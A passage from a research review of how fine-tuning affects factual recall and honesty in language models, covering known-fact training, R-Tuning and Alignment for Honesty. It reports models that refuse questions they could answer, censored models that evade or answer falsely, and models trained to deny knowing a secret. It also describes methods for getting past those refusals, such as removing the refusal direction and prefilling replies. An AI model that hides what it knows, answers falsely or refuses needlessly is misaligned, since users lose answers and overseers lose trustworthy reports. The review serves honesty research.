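| None (base model) | 38.8% | 82.0% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 50.5% | 79.5% |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | 85.2% |
| Attention layers only | 47.2% | 86.0% |

They report that standard fine-tuning lowered factual accuracy by 7.4 points, measured from the highest accuracy in any of the runs. Measured from the base model, the loss was about 2.5 points. The second figure is more relevant to a developer who wants to know how much instruction tuning reduces accuracy, and it is far smaller than the 15-point loss in the experiment where half the questions were Unknown.

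### When every fact of one kind is new

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that training on a small number of new facts can do serious harm if the training includes no known facts of the same kind. They invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university subject and a university. They further pretrained a Qwen2.5 model of the same size on biographies of 2,000 of these people to make those facts known. They used half of the 2,000 for training questions and half for the test. The other 1,000 people remained unknown to the model.

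A model fine-tuned only on known facts served as the baseline. When the researchers replaced all the birth-year questions in its training data with questions about the unknown people, accuracy on birth years the model had already learned fell from 54.9% to 25.2%. The other three kinds of fact gave similar results, and accuracy on real Wikidata questions also fell, from 19.9% to an average of about 16%. Accuracy on the affected kind of fact fell just as much after a single pass through the data, so stopping early, which worked for Gekhman and colleagues, may not help here.

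The researchers also replaced smaller shares of one kind of question with new facts. Accuracy fell gradually when the remaining known questions of that kind stayed in the training set. When the researchers removed those questions, accuracy collapsed even if the new facts amounted to only 5% of the original number. Part of that collapse may come from having far fewer examples of that kind of question to learn from.

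The damage also spread more to questions with similar wording than to questions with the same meaning. Training on new facts lowered performance by 26% on the same reasoning task, by 17% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by only 7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words. Dang and colleagues link this to attention. After learning new facts, the model paid less attention to the person's name and so relied more on the surrounding words. Holding the attention outputs close to their original values reduced the damage to the affected kind of fact and to the Wikidata questions. But attention to the names in the Wikidata questions fell further under this constraint, so a loss of attention can't be the whole explanation.

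Their remedy, KnownPatch, ends training with known facts. They trained the model first on new facts only, then on known facts that made up 5%, 10% or 20% of the data. With 20%, accuracy came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts, and shuffling the same data gave worse results. Even 5% helped substantially. Recall also improved for kinds of fact that the last stage didn't include, which suggests that the new facts had made the old ones harder to reach without erasing them. The test covered only old facts, so it doesn't show how many new ones the model retained after the last stage.

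### Checking training answers claim by claim

Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, published in August, applied the idea to long answers from real instruction data. They took 3,468 opening requests and answers from the OpenAssistant conversations and rewrote the answers to fit the base model, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has five steps:

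1. A stronger model, GPT-5 mini, splits each answer into separate claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five questions that the claim would answer.
3. The base model answers each question twice.
4. The stronger model checks whether each answer supports or contradicts the claim. The claim counts as known if at least two questions get a supporting answer and no more than two get a contradicting one.
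5. The stronger model rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

About 79% of the claims that needed stored knowledge passed the test. The researchers fine-tuned the base model separately on the original answers and on the rewritten ones, then asked each resulting model to write 500 biographies and describe 500 varied subjects from the WildHalu benchmark. Software checked the claims in their responses against Wikipedia or web search results.

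| Test | Training answers | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Original | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Biographies | Rewritten | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| WildHalu | Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% |
| WildHalu | Rewritten | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% |

Based on these figures, the number of unsupported claims in biographies fell from about 9,000 to about 2,000, while supported claims halved. The paper's main score rose from 34.1 to 76.4, but it counts every refusal as fully accurate. Without the refusals, the rewritten version would score about 52.

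No test rated helpfulness directly. The average over four benchmarks of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell only from 69.8 to 68.9. But the model trained on rewritten answers refused 30 of the 541 prompts in the instruction-following test, mostly requests for creative writing, where a missing fact is little reason to refuse. A simpler method called UNIT, which removes claims to which the base model assigns low probability, raised the share of supported claims in biographies to 45.1% with almost no refusals or loss of supported claims. UNIT may therefore be the better choice for a general assistant.

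Becker and colleagues also ran a controlled version of the experiment, which is the most direct test of Schulman's argument. They made three training sets with the same prompts, and each set had 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed only in which claims the answers kept.

| Known claims among those that need stored knowledge | Refusals on 500 biographies | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|
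| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models were trained on the same number of refusals, but the two that were also trained to state facts the base model lacked almost never refused. They wrote biographies in which about 60% of the claims were unsupported. This fits the idea that unknown facts in the training answers teach a model to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. It also complements the interference results, which concern facts the model did have. The evidence comes from one base model and one dataset. The answers in the 100% set were also somewhat longer, averaging 16.5 claims against 12.6 in the 0% set.

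### Comparing the remedies

Two further methods keep at least some of the difficult facts. *Gradual Learning* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes on MaybeKnown questions, re-sorts all the questions, and then trains on those that have become MaybeKnown, mixed with some HighlyKnown ones to limit forgetting. After the first stage with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model, 31% of the WeaklyKnown questions had become MaybeKnown or HighlyKnown, but only 3% of the Unknown ones had. Even this mild training moved 21% of the HighlyKnown questions to lower categories, though some of that was chance variation between tests. *PRISM* (Xu, Zheng and Song, 2026) keeps the doubtful claims in the training data and adds a penalty when the model becomes too confident in their key words, which requires labels for how well supported each sentence is.

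| Remedy | Tested by | What it needs from the base model | What it costs | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop training early | Gekhman and colleagues | Nothing, only a separate set of test questions | Most of the new facts | Old facts, unless a whole kind of fact is new |
| Remove unknown questions | Gekhman and colleagues | 170 answers per question | All of the new facts | Old facts, even after long training |
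| Train attention layers only | Kaplan and colleagues | Access to the weights | Nearly all the new facts and some answer quality | Old facts and the question format |
| Self-distillation | Kaplan and colleagues | A set of known questions and a saved copy of the lightly tuned model | Running a second model during training | Old facts and nearly all the new ones |
| Rewrite answers claim by claim | Becker and colleagues | Ten answers per claim | Many calls to a stronger model, shorter answers and needless refusals | Most general abilities |
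| Add known facts last | Dang and colleagues | Known facts for the last 5–20% of the data | Little extra training | Old facts, with no test of the new ones |
| Train in two stages | Li and colleagues | Up to 170 answers per question, and a second sorting after the first stage | Two rounds of training | Most old facts, while adding some weakly held ones |

The rows come from different models and tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Self-distillation has the best record on recall, since it is the only method in the table shown to keep old facts while the model learns nearly all the new ones. However, the models in that test had at most 8 billion parameters. Its tests also concern facts that the model held before training, so they don't show whether it would stop a model from inventing a biography of someone it has never read about. Only the experiments on rewritten answers measured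 that kind of invention.

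## What does the comparison imply for honesty training?

Honesty training aims to make a model say what it knows and admit what it doesn't know. The benchmark *BeHonest* (2024) scores these separately. The first score is how often a model declines questions beyond its knowledge, and the second is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions the model knows. A model that learns to decline more often will usually improve on the first score and get worse on the second.

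Instruction tuning complicates both aims, because the base model and its tuned version may not know the same things.

| If tuning | Saying what it knows | Admitting what it doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| only surfaces knowledge | The tuned model can already state whatever the base model can, so it needs only the habit of answering plainly | It should decline only what the base model can't answer either |
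| hides some facts | It has to regain access to them, which takes more than a truthful style | Its "I don't know" is misleading, since the facts are still in its weights |
| erases some facts | It has fewer facts to state | Its "I don't know" is correct |

Suppose a base model can answer 60 of 100 questions and its tuned version only 50 of those 60. If a developer uses the tuned model's answers to decide which questions it should decline, it will be trained to decline the other ten. If tuning only hid those facts, this teaches the model to deny knowledge it has. If the developer uses the base model's answers instead, the tuned model will be trained to state the ten facts. If tuning erased them, the training answers will then include facts the model doesn't know. In Becker and colleagues' experiment, adding unknown facts to the training answers made a model almost stop declining. The right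 choice depends on whether tuning hid or erased the facts, which can't be determined from a list of right and wrong answers.

### R-Tuning

The best-known method for teaching a model to decline comes from Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, who used the base model's own answers to decide what it should be unsure about. Their method has four steps:

1. The base model answers every training question once. Questions it gets right go into a "certain" set and the rest into an "uncertain" set.
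2. The researchers write each question out with its correct answer, then add "Are you sure you accurately answered the question based on your internal knowledge?" They follow this with "I am sure" for the certain set and "I am unsure" for the uncertain one.
3. They fine-tune the base model on these texts for one pass.
4. At test time, the tuned model answers a question and then completes "I am". The probabilities of the answer and of "sure" together give its confidence.

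The uncertain examples still contain the correct answer, so the model is trained on facts it may not know, though it also learns to mark them as doubtful. In a variant, the researchers replaced those answers with phrases such as "It is not known."

The main measure, average precision, ranks a model's answers from most to least confident. At each correct answer, it takes the share of answers so far that are right, then averages those shares. If two of four answers are right and the model ranks them first and second, the score is 100%. If it ranks them last, the score is the average of 1/3 and 2/4, or about 42%. On facts about topics absent from the training data, R-Tuning scored 77.3% with the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, compared with 64.1% for ordinary fine-tuning. With the 7-billion-parameter version, R-Tuning scored 74.6%, compared with 78.1% for ordinary fine-tuning.

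R-Tuning also made models decline between 87% and 99% of questions that have no answer, such as why mice can catch cats. The ordinary fine-tuned models declined at most 35%, although the prompt gave them that option.

Zhang and colleagues did not report how often their models declined questions they could have answered, but this can be calculated from their results for the variant with replaced answers. On new topics, the 7-billion-parameter base model answered 34.4% of all questions correctly. The tuned model answered only 28.1% of the questions, and the base model had been right on 63.1% of those, or 17.7% of all questions. The tuned model therefore declined almost half of the questions that the base model had answered correctly.

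| Model and topics | Base model right | Questions the tuned model answers | Share of those it gets right | Declined, of those the base model got right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, topics in the training data | 37.8% | 44.1% | 86.0% | 16% |
| 7B, new topics | 34.4% | 28.1% | 69.5% | 49% |
| 13B, topics in the training data | 41.5% | 44.0% | 87.1% | 17% |
| 13B, new topics | 34.5% | 30.2% | 76.1% | 40% |

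Some of the base model's right answers were probably lucky guesses, and a cautious model should decline to guess. Still, the rate of needless refusals more than doubled on new topics. Whether the added caution is worthwhile depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On new topics, the smaller model answered 43% of the questions correctly and 57% incorrectly after ordinary fine-tuning, while the refusing version answered 20% correctly and 9% incorrectly. If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, the refusing version scores higher when a wrong answer loses more than about half a point.

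### Alignment for Honesty

Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, measured needless refusals directly. They began with a chat model, Llama 2 Chat with 13 billion parameters, sampled ten answers to each of 8,000 trivia questions, and counted a question as known if at least one answer was right. They then compared three ways of writing the training answers:

- In the "absolute" method, known questions get one of the model's own correct answers, and unknown ones get a fixed apology for not being able to answer.
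- The "confidence" method adds the model's certainty to the known answers, as a percentage or in words, based on how many of the ten samples were right.
- The "multisample" method trains on all ten samples and replaces each wrong one with an apology. A question that the model gets right nine times in ten therefore appears with nine answers and one apology.

To score the result, they compared each question before and after training. Prudence is the share of refusals among questions that the model failed to answer before and still doesn't answer correctly. Over-conservativeness is the share of refusals among questions that it used to get right. The honesty score is

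honesty = ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness)

A model that always declines or never declines scores 50%. The table gives results for TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and then for real search queries.

| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No honesty training | 0% / 0.1% | 0% / 0% | 50.0% / 50.1% | 73.7% / 49.6% |
| Prompt that permits declining | 33.8% / 19.8% | 12.5% / 5.0% | 60.6% / 57.4% | 64.7% / 46.9% |
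| Absolute | 47.7% / 31.0% | 9.9% / 9.8% | 68.9% / 60.6% | 71.3% / 47.5% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% / 51.1% | 10.7% / 13.6% | 74.1% / 68.7% | 73.3% / 49.5% |
| Multisample | 67.7% / 64.7% | 15.9% / 24.4% | 75.9% / 70.2% | 68.9% / 44.3% |

The multisample method had the best honesty score, but on the search queries it declined a quarter of the questions that the model used to get right. Stating confidence in words gave nearly the same honesty score with almost no loss of accuracy, so it seems the better choice for most purposes. Ratings of general helpfulness barely changed with either method.

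These scores treat the chat model as the standard for what is known. In the example of the 100 questions, a tuned model that answered the 50 it gets right and declined the rest would have perfect prudence, no over-conservativeness and an honesty score of 100%. Measured against the base model, it would have declined 10 of 60 answerable questions, or 17%. Yang and colleagues also leave out questions that go from right to wrong during training, because they regard forgetting as separate from dishonesty. The distinction is sensible, and Kaplan and colleagues likewise interpret errors after fine-tuning as forgetting. But leaving those questions out means that an honesty score can rise while recall falls.

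### Declining after further training

Researchers have since mostly tried to make refusals more accurate or to stop further training from removing them. *Rejection Improves Reliability* (2024) found that supervised fine-tuning for honesty often generalises poorly and used reinforcement learning instead. R-Tuning nevertheless remained in use, and *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) applied it to models that read retrieved documents before answering.

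Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model less likely to decline unanswerable questions. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on questions that require combining several facts, and it then invented answers to questions that have none. About 60 training updates on honesty data restored most of its earlier behaviour. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal states from before the fine-tuning. The classifier still worked well on the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuning apparently preserved the distinction and changed only how the model used it.

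Shi and colleagues' comparison of remedies shows why a rise in refusals can mislead. On questions that mix real and made-up concepts, R-Tuning raised the fine-tuned model's F1 score for identifying the unanswerable ones from 35 to 68. But a model that declines every question would score 67 if half of them were unanswerable, and the gap between the fine-tuned model's refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 13.8 to 8.9 points. Shi and colleagues instead restored a small set of the network's weights to their earlier values and adjusted them to fit the rest, which gave an F1 score of 72 and a gap of 35.8 points. R-Tuning did much better on some of their other tests.

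Their starting model was already instruction-tuned, so they restored a behavior that earlier tuning had taught. They also tested whether the model declines unanswerable questions, not whether it recalls more facts. Their result is therefore not evidence that honesty training brings back lost recall.

A refusal can also hide knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) examined models trained to forget selected material, and found that fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" could produce a high refusal rate while the model retained much of the material. The paper argues that a refusal isn't honest if the model gives the answer after a simple follow-up question. Asking such questions would also be a suitable check for any model trained by R-Tuning or its successors, since it helps to distinguish a model that doesn't know the answer from one that has only learned to say it doesn't.

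### Models trained not to state what they know

Some developers train models to withhold facts. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open models from Chinese companies that refuse, evade or answer falsely when asked about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must hold at least some of the facts.

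The team wrote 90 test questions and compiled more than 1,500 facts that a good answer might include, taken from GPT-4.1 mini's responses and checked by another model. They sampled ten responses per question and counted a fact as stated if more responses mentioned it than contradicted it. They tried these methods on two Qwen3 models:

- a system prompt asking for complete honesty or encyclopedic neutrality
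- starting the model's reply with a rephrasing of the question, or having the model write the user's next message instead
- removing the internal direction linked to refusals, or adding one linked to truthfulness
- 16 earlier questions with truthful answers, placed in the conversation
- fine-tuning on honesty data about other topics
- a completion prompt without the chat template

The honesty data consists of conversations in which the assistant has been honest or deceptive. The user then asks "Was your previous response fully honest and unbiased?", and the model learns to reply truthfully. The completion prompt is a document about a censored AI system that evades the question. After a statement that a more objective system would have answered differently, the prompt ends with "Unbiased AI:" for the model to continue.

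| Method | Qwen3 32B: facts stated / contradicted | Qwen3-VL 8B: facts stated / contradicted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% / 22.2% | 26.5% / 43.8% |
| System prompt | 76.1% / 19.6% | 26.9% / 42.0% |
| Writing the user's next message | 53.6% / 21.0% | 18.4% / 20.7% |
| Starting the model's reply | 77.4% / 14.7% | 36.7% / 36.2% |
| Removing the refusal direction | 85.7% / 9.0% | 42.5% / 38.0% |
| Adding a truthfulness direction | 84.9% / 9.9% | 39.5% / 37.0% |
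| 16 truthful examples | 85.9% / 8.3% | 49.7% / 37.9% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 77.3% / 16.6% | 73.2% / 20.2% |
| Completion prompt | 85.1% / 7.5% | 60.9% / 22.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for reference | 97.8% / 0.8% | 97.8% / 0.8% |

Honesty fine-tuning nearly tripled the number of facts the smaller model stated. The training data didn't concern the censored subjects, and Qwen3 wrote the answers in it, so the extra facts must have come from the weights. This is the best available evidence that honesty training can make hidden knowledge easier to reach. But the same method helped the larger model much less than the completion prompt did.

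Honesty may not explain all of the improvement. In tests on ten separate development questions, fine-tuning on Alpaca's instruction data also made the model's answers more truthful, although it no longer helped once DeepSeek had rewritten the Alpaca answers. Including examples of unrelated chat in the conversation also helped. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that several of the successful methods disrupt the model's habit of hiding information without giving it the goal of being honest.

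The two black-box methods that did best also worked on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1 stated 26% of the facts with no help, 87% with the completion prompt and 92% with the 16 examples. The figures for Qwen3.5, which has 397 billion parameters, were 40%, 81% and 67%.

No method removed every error. After honesty fine-tuning, 37% of the smaller model's individual responses contradicted at least one fact, compared with 45% before, and its ten pooled responses contradicted a fifth of the facts. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted a fact in 13% of its responses even with the examples. Some of the facts that never appeared may be missing from the weights, since the reference list came from another company's model. The models were better at judging answers than at giving them. When the researchers presented a model's own answer as another system's, the larger Qwen3 distinguished truthful answers from untruthful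 ones with 86% balanced accuracy, and the smaller one did so with 83%.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) ran a more controlled test by training chat models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model gave advice suited to a woman but said it didn't know the user's gender. The researchers knew the information was present because the models acted on it. The models had learned not to disclose the secret when asked directly, but writing the start of a model's reply was among the most effective ways to reveal it.

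### Does the result carry over to lost facts?

Honesty training may not bring back the facts a model stopped stating after ordinary instruction tuning. Censorship training gives a model one habit that affects many facts, so a single change can bring them all back. Ordinary tuning doesn't seem to hide facts such as the area of a lake in this way. Dropping the chat template brought back many of the censored facts, but it didn't help Khalil and Mourad's tuned Gemma 3 models recall areas.

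Honesty training could teach a model a truthful style that spreads to new topics without improving its recall of them. After training, a model might reply "I'm not sure of the area" where it previously gave a wrong number. The model would be more honest, but the user still wouldn't learn the area.

Ordinary fine-tuning can also hide facts, though. The best evidence comes from *Knowing but Not Saying* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, August 2026). They fine-tuned the base Llama 3.1 8B on medical exam questions, and its exact-match accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 65% to 44%, while its MMLU score hardly changed. They then examined 300 questions that the base model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. In 77% of them, the fine-tuned model's answer was too long or in the wrong format. A prompt with four solved examples recovered the correct answer to 90% of the 300.

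This fits hidden knowledge better than erased knowledge, but what changed was largely how the model expressed its answers. The test counts an answer as wrong if it names the right person in a long sentence, so for practical purposes the model never lost many of these facts. Khalil and Mourad's area test required only a roughly correct number, so this explanation is much less likely to apply there.

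### The base model as a reference

Chen and colleagues also used the base model to protect recall. While fine-tuning on the medical questions, they penalised the model for moving away from the base model's next-token probabilities on 10,000 passages in the style of Wikipedia. TriviaQA accuracy after training was 52%, so the method prevented about a third of the loss. Ordinary training on the same passages lowered accuracy to 33%, so the base model's probabilities provided useful information that the text alone did not. Kaplan and colleagues' self-distillation is similar, but uses a lightly tuned copy as its reference.

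A base model is a poor reference for honesty because it has no single speaker whose honesty a developer could preserve. It continues an encyclopedia entry, a conspiracy forum post or a politician's denial in the voice of its author. Casademunt and colleagues' completion prompt produced a small example of this in tuned models. The same model wrote truthful statements after "Unbiased AI:" and sometimes went on to give false ones as examples of what a censored system would say.

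A base model is still useful for two narrower purposes: it can show which facts pretraining made available if the tester prompts it well, and its probabilities are often a better guide to uncertainty than those of its tuned version. But these don't determine what the assistant should say. Copying the base model's most likely answers would also copy common myths, and even Internal Coherence Maximization needs a prompt that makes truth the quality being judged.

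The comparison suggests sorting honesty-training questions by which of the two models can answer them. The tuned model should answer the questions it can and learn to decline those that neither model can answer after a serious attempt at elicitation. Questions that only the base model can answer should stay out of the refusal data until someone has tested whether the facts can be recovered.

### An experiment that would decide it

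A direct test would be to collect facts that a base model states but its tuned version doesn't, train the tuned version to be honest about other topics, and count how many of those facts it then states. Gemma 3 27B is a good candidate because the gap in recall between its base and tuned versions is large.

1. Ask both versions several thousand questions about precise facts, such as areas and venue capacities. Use completion prompts, chat requests with solved examples, and a prompt that lets the tuned model reason first.
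2. Make three sets: facts that only the base model states, facts that both state, and equally obscure facts that neither states.
3. Question the tuned model again with new samples before any training, to see how many "lost" facts return by luck.
4. Train one copy of the tuned model on honesty data about unrelated topics, containing no areas or capacities. Train a second copy on the same amount of ordinary chat data.
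5. Question both copies in the same way, and record right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately.

The third step includes a repeat because a small sample can miss a fact that the tuned model still states occasionally. Training on ordinary chat data is needed as a comparison because training on Alpaca also improved the censored models' answers. The effect of honesty training is therefore the number of lost facts that return after it, minus the number that return after ordinary training.

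| Facts only the base model stated | Facts neither version stated | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Many return | Few appear | Tuning had hidden them, and honesty training made them accessible |
| Mostly become refusals | Mostly become refusals | The model learned to admit ignorance without regaining recall |
| Mostly stay wrong | Mostly stay wrong | Honesty training did not carry over to this kind of question |

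The facts that both versions stated can be used to check whether the training has made the model too cautious. If many of them become refusals, it has, and a low count of returned facts would be weak evidence about what is in the model's weights. It would also help to ask each refusing model for its best guess, as *Unlearners Can Lie* recommends for refusals generally.

No published study seems to have tested whether honesty training on other topics recovers facts that a base model states and its fine-tuned version does not. Casademunt and colleagues trained on honesty data about other topics, but they looked for facts that developers had trained the models to suppress, and they did not compare the models with their base versions. Chen and colleagues tried to recover facts that a base model stated and its fine-tuned version did not, but they used a prompt instead of honesty training.

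Honesty training would most likely bring back some of Gemma 3's facts and turn many more of its wrong numbers into refusals, because a change of format had already failed to bring the areas back. Even if no facts returned, tuning might not have erased them, and a relearning test would still be needed to find out.
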